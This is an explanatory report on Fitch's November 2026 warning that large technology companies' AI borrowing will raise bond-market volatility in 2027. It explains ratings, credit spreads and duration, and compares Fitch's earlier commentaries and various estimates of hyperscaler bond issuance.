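# Fitch's November 2026 Warning That Big Tech's AI Borrowing Will Make Bond Markets More Volatile in 2027

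## What are Fitch Ratings, credit spreads and bond volatility?

Fitch Ratings is one of the three large international credit rating agencies, alongside Moody's and S&P Global Ratings. On 17 November 2026 it warned that the largest technology companies' borrowing for artificial intelligence (AI) would make bond markets more volatile in 2027. Investors call these companies hyperscalers because they run very large data centers and sell or use the computing power. The name usually covers Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. For years most of them could pay for data centers with their own cash. *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that this cash no longer covers their AI spending and that they have turned to lenders.

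Much of that lending takes the form of bonds. A bond is a loan that a company splits into tradable pieces. The buyer pays roughly the face value, collects a fixed yearly interest payment (the coupon), and gets the face value back when the bond matures, which may be three or forty years later. Until then, the holder can sell the bond at the current market price. A company's bonds can lose value even if it makes every payment on time, so a warning about volatile bond markets is not a warning that Amazon or Meta will fail to pay. Fitch's ratings measure only the risk of not being paid.

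### What a rating covers

A rating agency gives an opinion on how likely a borrower is to pay its debts. The borrower supplies information, some of it not public, and a committee rather than a single analyst decides the rating. The borrower usually pays for the rating, and investors see it for free. This creates an obvious conflict of interest, which critics strongly attacked after the 2008 financial crisis, when mortgage securities with top ratings collapsed. The agencies answer that their business depends on investors trusting them.

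Fitch Ratings' *Rating Definitions* (2024) sets out a scale that runs from AAA, for the lowest expectation of default, through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C, to RD and D for borrowers that have already defaulted in some form. A plus or minus sign marks finer steps from AA down to CCC. Ratings of BBB- and above are investment grade, and lower ratings are speculative grade, which traders call high-yield or junk. Fitch describes that line as a market convention, but it matters in practice because many pension funds, insurers and bond funds have rules that limit how much junk they may hold.

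Fitch's letter ratings rank borrowers against one another and are not tied to fixed probabilities of default. Fitch considers an AA company safer than a BBB company, but it does not claim that either has, say, a 1% chance of defaulting within five years. The ratings also exclude the risk that a bond loses market value because interest rates move or buyers become scarce, so they do not measure the price swings that the November warning concerns. Market conditions can affect a rating only when they affect a borrower's ability to pay or refinance its debt.

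Fitch also attaches signals about where a rating may go next. An outlook (positive, stable, negative or, occasionally, evolving) shows the likely direction over one to two years. A rating watch is more urgent. It usually follows a specific event, such as a takeover, and Fitch generally resolves it fairly quickly. Neither commits the agency to a change, and a rating with a stable outlook can still move. Fitch announces its decisions in a document known as a rating action commentary. One from November 2022, Fitch Ratings' *Fitch Downgrades Oracle's IDR to 'BBB'; Outlook Negative; Rating Watch Resolved* (2022), used all three tools at once: the agency cut Oracle from BBB+ to BBB, ended the negative watch that had preceded the cut, and set a negative outlook on the new rating. (IDR stands for issuer default rating, the grade for the company as a whole.)

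Even reporters confuse a change in outlook with a change in rating. At the end of October 2026, S&P changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative but left the rating at AA-. IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) reported this correctly but also referred to a "downgrade decision", although S&P had said only that a downgrade might come within two years.

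Fitch's warning about technology borrowing, issued on 17 November 2026, is a market commentary, which does not directly change any company's rating or outlook. Fitch publishes many commentaries on industries, countries and the world economy. *Fitch* (Zengin Okay, 2026), an article for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, summarised one on global risks from 28 October. In that commentary, Fitch wrote that all the main risks it tracks had worsened in the third quarter, and it named threats to the AI investment boom, Middle Eastern tensions that kept energy expensive, and tighter financing. It also forecast interest rates.

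### How Fitch rates the hyperscalers

Fitch's last decision on a hyperscaler before the warning was on Oracle, the weakest of the five. On 2 November 2026 it affirmed Oracle at BBB with a stable outlook, according to 东方财富网's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026), a notice on a Chinese financial news site. Fitch expected Oracle's free cash flow (cash from operations minus spending on long-lived assets such as data centers) to stay negative in the short term and turn clearly positive in fiscal 2029. It judged that more than $37 billion of cash and securities, plus $20 billion of new financing, would probably cover Oracle's near-term investment. A company can therefore spend more cash than it generates for several years and keep its rating, if the agency believes its cash flow will recover.

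That tolerance has a limit. Fitch said in February that it would take negative action on Oracle if the company's debt stayed above 3.5 times EBITDA, or above 4 times with rents included, according to an August Reuters analysis on the website of the exchange operator Euronext. EBITDA, or earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, is a rough measure of yearly operating earnings.

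Amazon's rating is much higher. Fitch rated the notes it sold in July 2026 AA- with a stable outlook, according to FI Desk's *Amazon issues bumper debt offering*. For Meta's bond sales in October 2025 and April 2026, Credit Flow Research's list shows ratings from Moody's and S&P but none from Fitch. Moody's rates all five companies, so its grades can be used to compare them. The grades come from its report *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (23 February 2026), and some may have changed since. Moody's uses different letters, so the last column translates them.

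| Company | Fitch | Moody's, February 2026 | Same step in Fitch's letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | – | Aaa, stable | AAA |
| Alphabet | – | Aa2, stable | AA |
| Meta | – | Aa3, stable | AA- |
| Amazon | AA-, stable (July 2026) | A1, positive | A+ |
| Oracle | BBB, stable (2 November 2026) | Baa2, negative | BBB |

A dash means only that there is no dated, public Fitch rating to cite. Fitch also produces private ratings, which it gives only to the borrower or its agents.

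All five are rated investment grade. Oracle, two steps above junk, is the only one close to losing that status. Every rating agency considers default very unlikely for the other four, so their bondholders have more reason to worry about the bonds' price than about default.

### Yield, spread and price

A bond's yield is the yearly return that a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding the bond to maturity. For a company's bond it has two parts:

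yield = government yield + credit spread

The government yield is what a government bond of similar maturity pays, which for dollar bonds means a US Treasury. The credit spread is the extra yield investors want for lending to the company instead. It compensates them for the risk of default and the risk that the bond will be hard to sell when they need the money. Traders quote spreads in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. If a ten-year Treasury yields 4.50% and a company's ten-year bond yields 5.25%, the spread is 75 basis points.

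The price falls when either part rises, because the coupon is fixed. Suppose that a bond with a face value of $100 pays a coupon of C dollars a year for n years. At a yield of y, its price is:

price = C/(1 + y) + C/(1 + y)² + … + (C + 100)/(1 + y)ⁿ

Each term is the value today of one future payment. A higher y makes every denominator larger and every term smaller, so the price falls. For example, if new bonds from the same company pay 5.50%, nobody will pay full price for an old one that pays 5.25%, so its seller has to accept less.

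Investors rarely work through the whole sum. They use a shortcut:

percentage price change ≈ −spread duration × change in spread

Spread duration is the approximate percentage by which a bond's price falls when its spread rises by one percentage point. If a bond has a spread duration of 8 and its spread rises by 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points), its price falls by about 8 × 0.25 = 2%. On a $25 billion issue, that is a paper loss of about $500 million for the holders. Those who keep the bond to maturity still get their money back if the company pays.

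Spread duration grows with maturity, because distant payments lose more value when the yield rises. For the bonds that Meta sold in April 2026, it is about 4.4 for the five-year bond, 7.7 for the ten-year bond and 14.3 for the forty-year bond. These estimates use the coupons that Credit Flow Research lists and assume that the bonds sold at about face value. The same rise of 25 basis points would therefore lower the bonds' prices by about 1.1%, 1.9% and 3.6%, so the forty-year bond would lose more than three times as much as the five-year bond.

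The shortcut is less accurate for large moves. If the yield on Meta's ten-year bond rose by one percentage point, the shortcut would give a price fall of 7.7%, while the full calculation would give about 7.4%.

An ordinary fixed-rate bond loses almost the same value from a rise in the government yield as from an equal rise in the spread, but a floating-rate bond responds differently to each. Amazon's July sale included $750 million of floating-rate notes due in 2029, which FI Desk reported pay interest at 0.58 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans backed by US Treasuries. When SOFR rises, the interest on the notes rises with it, so their price hardly moves. But the 0.58 points are fixed, so if investors come to want 0.80 points for lending to Amazon, the price of the notes has to fall.

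### Three meanings of "bond volatility"

Volatility is how much something varies over a period. Analysts usually measure it as the standard deviation of daily, weekly or monthly changes. In the bond market the word can refer to at least three things, and a forecast of more volatility could be right about one and wrong about the others.

Bond volatility can mean swings in government yields, which move the price of nearly every fixed-rate bond, including those of companies with no connection to AI. The Straits Times reported in October 2026 that rising Treasury yields were unsettling financial markets, and linked the rise partly to technology companies' borrowing. Zengin Okay reported that Fitch, in its commentary of 28 October, expected the ten-year Treasury yield to ease to 4.8% by the end of 2027 but saw a risk that yields would turn out higher. Oil prices, inflation and central banks also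 move these yields, so it is hard to say how much of any swing comes from AI.

Bond volatility can also mean swings in credit spreads, for one company, one industry or the whole corporate market. Spreads and government yields sometimes move in opposite directions. If Treasury yields fall by 30 basis points in a week and a company's spread rises by 30, the price of its bond barely changes. Someone watching only prices would miss the sharp rise in the extra yield investors demand to hold the company's debt instead of the government's.

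Volatility can also mean uneven access to the market, where borrowers can sell new bonds easily one month but only at high interest rates, or not at all, the next. In its outlook for 2027, S&P expected credit to stay available overall but thought weaker borrowers could pay more and lose access sooner, as EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026) reported on 4 December. Uneven access is easy to miss in price data because a bond that a company decided not to sell has no price.

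None of the three requires a default or a downgrade. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and another $25 billion in April 2026, with the same ratings both times, Aa3 from Moody's and AA- from S&P. The coupon on the ten-year bond rose from 4.875% to 5.25%, and on the twenty-year bond from 5.50% to 6.20%. Higher government yields can explain part of such an increase, but spreads rose as well. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026), nearly all six portions of the April sale carried higher risk premiums than the October bonds. Orders peaked at $96 billion, down from about $125 billion in October, but that was still almost four times what Meta wanted to borrow, so it had no trouble raising the money at the higher rates.

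If the bonds that investors bought in October had traded at the yields Meta paid in April, the ten-year bond would have lost about 3% of its price in six months and the twenty-year bond about 8%. S&P's negative outlook came half a year later.

A spread can also be wide without being volatile. A weak company's bonds might trade at a spread of 300 basis points month after month. The spread's volatility is then zero, and the holder collects three percentage points a year above the government yield. A strong company's spread might be 50 basis points, then 70, 45, 75 and 50 over five months. Its monthly changes have a standard deviation of about 25 basis points. At a spread duration of 8, the jump from 45 to 75 lowers the bond's price by 2.4%. The extra yield for lending to that company is about 0.6% a year, so it would take four years to earn back the loss if the spread stayed at its new level.

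## What did Fitch say on 17 November 2026, and why?

On 17 November 2026, Fitch warned that AI borrowing by the largest technology companies would make bond markets more volatile in 2027. The text of the warning is not readily available, so only its date and gist are certain. It is unclear whether Fitch meant swings in government yields, swings in credit spreads or uneven access to the market. The gist includes no forecast of downgrades or defaults, and Fitch had affirmed Oracle's rating two weeks earlier.

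Fitch's earlier statements are much easier to trace. The agency commented on AI and credit at least four times between July and October, and those comments help show which part of the November warning was new.

### July 2026: an AI correction becomes a leading risk

In late 2025, Fitch Ratings' *Global Risk Outlook 4Q25* (2025) listed AI development as one of many risks, alongside the growth of private credit (loans that investment funds make directly to companies), geopolitical risks and very high government debt. Fitch called its central forecast for global credit "fairly benign", although it thought the world economy had probably passed a peak and that this made a shock more likely to do damage.

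By the following July, Fitch had raised an AI-related market correction to one of its two main short-term risks, alongside the conflict between the United States and Iran. *Fitch avertizează că o corecție semnificativă se conturează în sectorul tehnologic* (Jucan, 2026) reported this on 28 July, citing Fitch's Global Risk Outlook for the third quarter of 2026. The Standard's *Fitch warns AI market correction emerging as major global credit risk*, a Reuters report, called the outlook the bluntest warning so far from any major rating agency.

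Fitch's argument started with the high price of shares. The cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio of the S&P 500, which divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years, had climbed close to the levels of the late-1990s dotcom boom. Investors who pay such prices are counting on large profits later. Fitch thought uncertainty about AI revenues, regulation, competition and disruption to the labour market could set off a large, prolonged fall in share prices.

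Fitch treated falling share prices as a credit risk because the US economy had come to depend on the AI boom. It estimated that investment in information technology had directly added 1.4 percentage points to US economic growth in the first quarter. Much of the hardware comes from abroad, and imports subtract from GDP, so the net effect on growth may have been smaller. Rising share prices had also made households richer and more willing to spend. A correction would weaken both investment and household spending, so companies with no connection to AI would sell less and find their debts harder to pay.

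Business Today's *Fitch Global Risk Outlook* (2026) reported that Fitch saw the AI boom fuelling record share valuations, corporate borrowing and capital spending. US corporate bond issuance rose 26% in the first half of the year, largely because of AI, according to The Standard. Fitch counted $182 billion of investment-grade bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Nvidia, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. It projected that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would rise by more than 75% this year, to $700 billion.

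Neither list matches the usual five hyperscalers. Microsoft appears only among the big spenders and Oracle only among the bond issuers, while Nvidia mainly sells chips to the others. So Fitch may mean a different group each time it refers to "large technology companies", and subtracting the $182 billion from the $700 billion would not show how much of the spending the companies funded themselves.

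The Next Web's *An AI correction is now a top global credit risk, Fitch says* linked the outlook to a warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, that an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 crisis. In October, Fitch described a much milder adverse scenario for the United States.

A separate Fitch report on US credit, released at about the same time, is closer in subject to the November warning. According to Times of Oman's *US credit outlook tied to AI investment confidence* (2026), published on 27 July, Fitch thought the US credit outlook increasingly depended on confidence in AI investment. Fitch also wrote that the bonds and shares companies planned to sell in the second half of 2026 "will test market capacity to absorb new supply".

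This supply problem differs from a market correction, which begins when investors lose faith in AI profits. It can arise while investors still believe in those profits, because companies want to sell more bonds than investors will buy at current yields. Fitch connected the two by noting that the test would come while share prices were high and rested on optimistic assumptions about the returns on AI.

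In July, though, most of the damage Fitch could already see came from the Iran conflict and interest rates, and AI was a further risk to its forecast. Fitch revised its sector outlooks mostly downward. (These outlooks describe whether conditions in an industry are likely to improve or worsen, and do not change any company's rating.) The sectors with a "deteriorating" outlook included US homebuilders, building products, utilities and airlines. Fitch expected mortgage rates of 6.5%, and it thought the conflict and the jump in fuel prices would eat into wages and slow consumer spending.

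### October 2026: greater risks and a benign outlook

On 28 October, Fitch said that all the main global risks had worsened in the third quarter. On 29 October, *US credit outlook remains broadly benign despite higher rates, AI funding risks* (Times of Oman, 2026) reported that Fitch took a calmer view of the United States. "Benign" here means that Fitch expected most borrowers to keep paying without much trouble.

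These two positions are compatible because the global statement described what might go wrong, while the US outlook described what Fitch thought most likely to happen. The chance of an AI bust could double from, say, 10% to 20%, and a benign outcome would still be more likely. Fitch did not publish such probabilities with these statements, so they don't show how much more likely it thought a bust had become.

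On AI, the global statement was mainly about overbuilding. Yicai's *惠誉警告称，人工智能热潮和收益率上升威胁全球市场* (2026) reported Fitch's warning that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed sustainable demand. If companies then sharply lowered their expectations of long-term AI revenue, Zengin Okay wrote, capital spending could fall steeply, affecting businesses throughout the AI supply chain and capital markets more widely. Fitch also thought share prices over the previous few months showed growing doubt about whether AI investment had gone too far.

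The US report described a more specific way this could happen. Fitch pointed to stronger competition and to cheaper open-weight models, which are AI models anyone can download and run. If customers can get similar work from these models for less, companies that sell access to their own models have to cut their prices. Each data center then earns less, and the companies that pay for data centers have reason to build fewer. Fitch thought this could make companies reconsider their spending plans over the next one to three years. Much of that period falls after 2027, so this argument only partly supports a warning specifically about 2027.

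In Fitch's adverse scenario, a fall in AI share prices pushes the United States into recession and GDP shrinks by 0.6% in 2027. That is about 2.7 percentage points below its central forecast of 2.1% growth. The downturn would be serious but much milder than in 2009, when US GDP fell by about 2.6%.

Fitch's central forecast had improved since July. It raised its US growth forecasts for both 2026 and 2027 by 0.2 percentage points because consumers were still spending and companies were investing heavily in AI. IT investment grew about 18% year on year in the second quarter, the same pace as in the first. Fitch feared that AI investment might collapse, but for now it was helping borrowers to pay their debts.

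| | July reports | October reports |
|---|---|---|
| US growth forecast for 2026 | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Forecast for the Federal Reserve's rate at the end of 2026 | 3.75% | 4.25% |
| US corporate bond issuance, change on a year earlier | +26% (first half) | +24.5% (first nine months) |
| Default rate in US private credit | 6.0% (May) | 6.3% (September) |

The issuance figures partly answer the question Fitch had raised in July about the market's capacity. Companies kept selling bonds at nearly the same pace through September, and investment-grade spreads were still near their lowest levels in several years at the end of October. Investors had absorbed the extra supply without demanding much more yield from investment-grade borrowers as a group. The average can hide increases for individual companies such as Meta, which had to pay higher risk premiums in April than in the previous October. Even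 so, the figures are evidence against the idea that heavy issuance must quickly disrupt the whole market.

Conditions were much worse for weak borrowers. Yields on debt rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, had risen by about 4.8 percentage points since January. A rise of that size lowers the price of a bond with a duration of three by roughly 13%. Defaults in private credit reached a record. Fitch also expected defaults on leveraged loans, loans to companies that already carry heavy debt, to rise towards 4.5%.

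Fitch said that higher interest rates and "rising AI-related funding needs" would test lower-rated companies and those most sensitive to rates. So it expected AI borrowing to also put pressure on companies that aren't borrowing for AI. A retailer with a junk rating, for example, has to find lenders in a market where Amazon and Meta are offering tens of billions of dollars of much safer bonds.

### The interest-rate forecasts

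In July, Fitch dropped its forecast of interest rate cuts in 2026 and expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to keep its policy rate at 3.75%. By late October, Fitch expected the Federal Reserve to raise the rate to 4.25% in December and keep it there through 2027.

The Fed had already made half of that change. In September it voted unanimously to raise rates for the first time in three years, and on 28 October it held its target range at 3.75% to 4%. Fitch's figures correspond to the top of the range, so a forecast of 4.25% means one more quarter-point increase. Fitch described the Fed's new chair as more hawkish, meaning more willing to raise rates to bring down inflation.

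An increase of that size matters very little to a hyperscaler. Amazon would pay less than $2 million more a year on its $750 million of floating-rate notes, and most of the hyperscalers' bonds pay fixed coupons. Leveraged loans usually have floating rates, so a company with $2 billion of them would pay an extra $5 million a year out of far smaller earnings. This is one reason Fitch could call the overall outlook benign and still worry about weaker borrowers.

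The ten-year Treasury yield affects long-term bond prices more than the Fed's rate does. In its central forecast, Fitch expected bond yields to stabilise, with the ten-year yield at 4.8% by the end of 2027. If that yield were half a percentage point higher than forecast, a corporate bond with a duration of 7.7 would be worth about 3.9% less, even if its credit spread did not change.

Fitch gave several reasons that yields might be higher, and AI borrowing was not the most prominent. In its global statement, Fitch linked the recent rise in yields to higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. It warned that oil would cost more than it expected if the disruption to shipments through the Strait of Hormuz lasted beyond the first quarter of 2027. In the US report, it said that both large technology companies' borrowing and the large supply of Treasury bonds were affecting funding conditions.

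### What the November warning added

In most of its statements from July to October, Fitch warned of what would happen if the AI boom ended. Investors would lose confidence, share prices would fall, companies would cut spending, and the economy and credit would suffer. The November warning, judging by its gist, is about the borrowing itself. Bond markets could become more volatile even if the boom continued, because companies would sell more bonds.

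Fitch had raised this possibility in July, when it described new supply as a test of the market's capacity in the second half of 2026. That left open whether the market could absorb the supply. In November Fitch extended the concern to 2027 and forecast that bond markets would become more volatile. The November statement is therefore firmer, but without the text there is no way to know how large an effect Fitch expected or how confident it was.

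A boom and a bust would affect bonds differently. If AI spending keeps growing, the companies will probably keep borrowing, and the main pressure on prices will come from the supply of new bonds, which is the risk Fitch warned about. If spending collapses, they will need to sell fewer new bonds, which should support prices, but investors may demand a wider spread on existing bonds because they doubt that the data centers will pay for themselves.

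The warning is consistent with the benign outlook if by volatility Fitch meant that of credit spreads, since a company's spread can swing widely without making the company any less able to repay its debt.

If Fitch meant access to the market, its warning fits less well with its benign outlook. Large companies with plenty of cash can wait for a better month to sell bonds. A weak company whose debt falls due in a bad month may have to accept a very high rate, and if nobody will lend to it, it defaults. Volatility then causes the kind of loss that ratings measure. Fitch's outlook already allowed for trouble among lower-rated borrowers, though, so it would take many such defaults to prove it wrong.

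The warning is hardest to reconcile with Fitch's October forecast that government yields would stabilise, but a year-end forecast still allows for large movements before then. If the ten-year Treasury yield climbed to 5.6% in the spring of 2027, dropped to 4.4% in the autumn and finished the year at 4.8%, Fitch's year-end forecast would be exactly right. Yet the price of a bond with a duration of 7.7 would have swung by about 9%. If Fitch did mean government yields in November, it was expecting them to be more volatile than its October forecast had suggested.

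On 26 November, after the warning, webindia123's *Fitch sets 'Neutral' global sovereign outlook for 2027* (2026) reported that Fitch still expected broadly stable economic and credit conditions for governments in 2027. Fitch forecast global growth of about 2.5%, supported partly by continued AI investment. It also said that a major bond-market shock or a sharp correction in AI investment could weaken this outlook, and listed the two as separate risks.

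In that report, Fitch also expected government debt worldwide to grow by more than $7 trillion in 2027, to $115 trillion. The $182 billion of bonds it had counted from six technology companies in July is less than 3% of that increase. The comparison is rough, because one figure covers bonds sold and the other covers net growth in debt, but it suggests that governments will affect the total supply of bonds far more than technology companies will. The technology companies matter more in the smaller market for investment-grade corporate bonds, where a few borrowers can account for a large share of new sales.

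## How much are the largest technology companies borrowing for AI?

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold about $296 billion of bonds between January and early November 2026. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported this Goldman Sachs count in *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026). The five companies sold $108 billion in all of 2025, according to an earlier Goldman report summarised in 中财网's *高盛预测2027年科技巨头AI投资35%靠债务* (2026). Other totals for 2026 range from $182 billion to more than $680 billion, mostly because they cover different borrowers and different kinds of debt.

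### Why profitable companies borrow

A hyperscaler pays for a data center and its chips upfront and earns the money back over years. That delay mattered little while advertising, online shopping and software brought in more cash than the companies spent on construction. The Federal Reserve said in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report that strong cash flow had reduced the hyperscalers' need to borrow, at least until 2026 (reported in 樊, 2026, *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网*).

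Goldman's July figures for the five companies show how quickly spending has grown:

| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $405bn | $750bn | about $1.2tn |
| Bonds sold | $108bn | $250bn | $400bn–$420bn |
| Bonds as a share of spending | 27% | 33% | 35% |

Borrowing is growing mostly because the companies are spending more, rather than because they are relying more on debt. If they covered only 27% of their 2027 spending with bonds, as in 2025, they would still sell about $320 billion. Even at 35%, they would need nearly $800 billion from other sources, mainly their operations but also savings, new shares and other kinds of loan.

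Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time since the company went public. In the third quarter, Meta took in $32.8 billion from its operations and spent $34.9 billion on capital investment, which left it $2.1 billion short, according to *美科技巨头集体举债* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 国际金融报. Goldman found that the five companies' combined free cash flow was also negative that quarter.

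S&P Global Ratings expects the shortfall to last. Its *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), a summary of its August research, forecasts negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 for all six companies it covers, the usual five and SpaceX, with no recovery until 2029. S&P also projects that the six companies' combined capital spending will pass $1.3 trillion by 2027, so it must expect their operations to generate less cash than that.

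A company with a shortfall can draw on its cash before it borrows. Meta held $82.5 billion of cash and securities at the end of September, enough to cover its third-quarter shortfall almost forty times, yet it had raised $25 billion from bonds in the spring. Companies in this position borrow early to keep a reserve and prepare for much larger bills. Meta plans capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026.

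Most of the hyperscalers' bonds mature in five years or more, according to IESE Insight, a business school publication. 国际金融报 reported that companies prefer long maturities because data centers earn back their cost slowly, and long-term debt can be repaid from those earnings. That reasoning is weaker for the chips inside, which may be out of date long before a forty-year bond matures.

### Bond sales by company

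No public source gives a full total for each company, but the largest bond sales are well documented. *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026) lists most of the sales in the table below, which leaves out smaller ones.

| Company | Largest dollar sales in 2026 | Sales in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $37bn (March), $25bn (July) | €14.5bn (March) |
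| Alphabet | $25bn | €9bn (May), second sale launched 2 November |
| Meta | $25bn (sold in April, issued in May) | – |
| Oracle | $25bn (February) | – |
| Microsoft | $25bn (29 October) | – |

The five companies' bond sales in the US market reached $182.0 billion by 30 October 2026, according to Atkins. They were $93.3 billion in 2025 and less than $17 billion in 2024. The dollar sales in the table account for $162 billion of the 2026 total, and smaller sales make up the other $20 billion or so. Amazon's two large sales come to $62 billion, about a third of the 2026 total.

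IESE Insight puts Oracle's February borrowing at $30 billion rather than $25 billion. The higher figure may include other securities that Oracle sold at the same time.

Ten of the 21 largest bond sales ever in the US market took place in the first ten months of 2026, by Atkins's count. Amazon's $37 billion sale in March was the biggest of the ten. Nvidia and SpaceX sold $25 billion each. But AI does not explain every sale on the list, which also includes $25 billion from the software company Salesforce and $30 billion from the media company Skydance.

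### The run of deals from 29 October

The five hyperscalers completed five bond sales worth $67 billion in about a week, 23% of all the bonds they had sold since January. Early autumn had been quieter, and some at Goldman had expected the calm to last.

Microsoft went first, with a bond sale expected to raise $25 billion. *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026) described it as the company's first US investment-grade bond sale in more than nine years. Microsoft had sold $19.75 billion of bonds in 2016 and $17 billion in 2017, around the time it bought LinkedIn. It planned to use the new money for general purposes, including capital spending, and offered bonds with maturities from two to forty years, according to *微软(MSFT.US)时隔9年重返美国投资级债市 拟筹250亿美元加码AI投资* (智通财经, 2026).

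Microsoft's return matters because it is the strongest borrower of the five, with the top rating from both Moody's and S&P, and was the best placed to fund its spending without borrowing. But it had just reported more than $50 billion of capital spending in one quarter, a rate at which $25 billion lasts about six weeks.

Alphabet followed on 2 November with its second euro bond sale of the year. Investors expected Meta, Amazon and Microsoft to sell bonds in Europe as well, and the fund manager Fidelity International estimated that €40 billion to €60 billion of such bonds would follow. Europe still provides a small part of the money. 国际金融报, citing Reuters, put technology companies' bond sales for the year at more than $250 billion in the United States, up 81%, and at $39.3 billion in Europe, up about 5%.

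Goldman attributed the rush partly to negative free cash flow in the third quarter. It also said some companies had moved up fundraising planned for 2027 because they feared investors might become less willing to lend. Meta and Microsoft gave similar reasons. Meta wrote in a securities filing that it needed to secure capital before competitors used up the available sources, according to 华尔街见闻. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company was ready to raise money when market conditions were favourable, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026).

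Borrowing early protects each company against a bad month in the bond market. But when several companies do it at once, investors have to buy a large part of a year's bond supply within days.

### Why the totals differ

One reason the totals differ is that they include different borrowers. Goldman's $296 billion and Atkins's $182 billion both cover the usual five companies, but Atkins counted only notes sold in the US market and stopped at 30 October. Up to $42 billion of the late run of borrowing came after that date. Most of the remaining gap is probably bonds in other currencies. *高盛警告：AI债务市场进入“风暴眼”，短暂喘息之后将迎来更大冲击* (卜, 2026) reported an estimate by the Goldman trader Jeffrey Papai that about a fifth of the hyperscalers' bond borrowing is not in dollars.

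Atkins's $182 billion is the same number Fitch gave in July, but only by coincidence, because Fitch counted a different group of companies over a shorter period.

The larger totals include companies other than the hyperscalers. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) put all investment-grade bonds related to AI at about $368 billion. That is $72 billion more than Goldman's figure for the five, and Nvidia and SpaceX alone account for $50 billion. Estimates that include high-yield bonds range from $570 billion to $680 billion. Many companies that build data centers have weak credit ratings or none, so much of their debt appears only in these broader totals.

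The Federal Reserve has one of the broadest measures, covering debt that finances "advanced computing", whoever the borrower is. It includes structured credit (securities backed by a pool of loans or other assets) and project finance (loans to be repaid by a single project, such as one data center). Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reported that this debt issuance passed $680 billion by October, about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023. The Fed includes bonds sold under Rule 144A, which lets companies sell to large institutions without registering the bonds with the securities regulator. The true total is higher by an unknown amount because the Fed leaves out private placements under Section 4(a)(2), which a borrower typically negotiates directly with a few lenders.

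| Total for 2026 | Whose debt | What it covers | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| $182bn (Atkins) | Five hyperscalers | Senior notes sold in the US market | 30 October |
| $296bn (Goldman, in 华尔街见闻) | Five hyperscalers | Bonds, apparently in all currencies | Early November |
| About $500bn (AFP, in The Straits Times) | Technology sector | Borrowing to pay for AI, not defined further | End of September |
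| $599bn (market estimate, in EconoTimes) | AI-related borrowers | AI-related debt, not defined further | Late November |
| More than $680bn (Federal Reserve, in Lichtenberg) | Anyone financing advanced computing | Public deals and Rule 144A securities | October |

The $500 billion reported by the news agency AFP is about twice the Reuters figure for technology companies' US bond sales, even though AFP's count ended a month earlier. AFP's figure must therefore include loans, or borrowers that Reuters does not class as technology companies. The $599 billion is more recent than the Fed's figure but smaller, so it cannot be a later reading of the same measure. EconoTimes warned against treating either of these two figures as part of the other.

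Some estimates appear to disagree only because they were made on different dates. EconoTimes gave a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for the five hyperscalers. Subtracting the $67 billion run of deals from Goldman's total leaves $229 billion, so the low figure may be the same total from a week earlier, before those deals.

EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026) reported that AI-linked borrowing was expected to exceed $800 billion in 2026. Days later, Fed governor Michael Barr said that the debt on the balance sheets of the seven largest AI companies would probably pass $800 billion by the end of the year. Barr's figure covers everything the companies owe, including money borrowed years ago, while the other figure, as EconoTimes described it, covers only new borrowing in 2026. Both may be the same number, described differently.

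AI's share of the bond market also depends on definitions. The Fed found that advanced computing made up about 31% of investment-grade bond sales by nonfinancial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Bank of England estimated AI's share at about 8%, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank counted only hyperscalers' bonds, which it expected to exceed $305 billion in 2026, and divided them by a much larger total. That total, close to $4 trillion, probably includes banks' bonds and sales outside the United States.

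Fitch's warning was about the largest technology companies, so the figures of roughly $300 billion are the most relevant to it. The broader totals better show how much AI debt of all kinds investors are being asked to hold.

### What the 2027 forecasts cover

Goldman's largest figure for 2027, $1.2 trillion, is probably a forecast of capital spending rather than borrowing. The Straits Times reported it as the amount Goldman expected technology companies to borrow. But 中财网 and البيان's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* (2026), from a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, both give nearly $1.2 trillion as Goldman's forecast of the five hyperscalers' capital spending. To borrow that much, the five companies would have to finance all of that spending with debt. AFP seems to have confused spending with borrowing.

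In July, Goldman forecast bond issuance equal to 35% of that spending, or $420 billion, which 中财网 rounds to about $400 billion. By early November, Goldman had raised its forecast to $440 billion. It also expected about $300 billion of investment-grade and high-yield project finance, bringing the total to about $740 billion. That total excludes borrowing by chipmakers, utilities and the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI.

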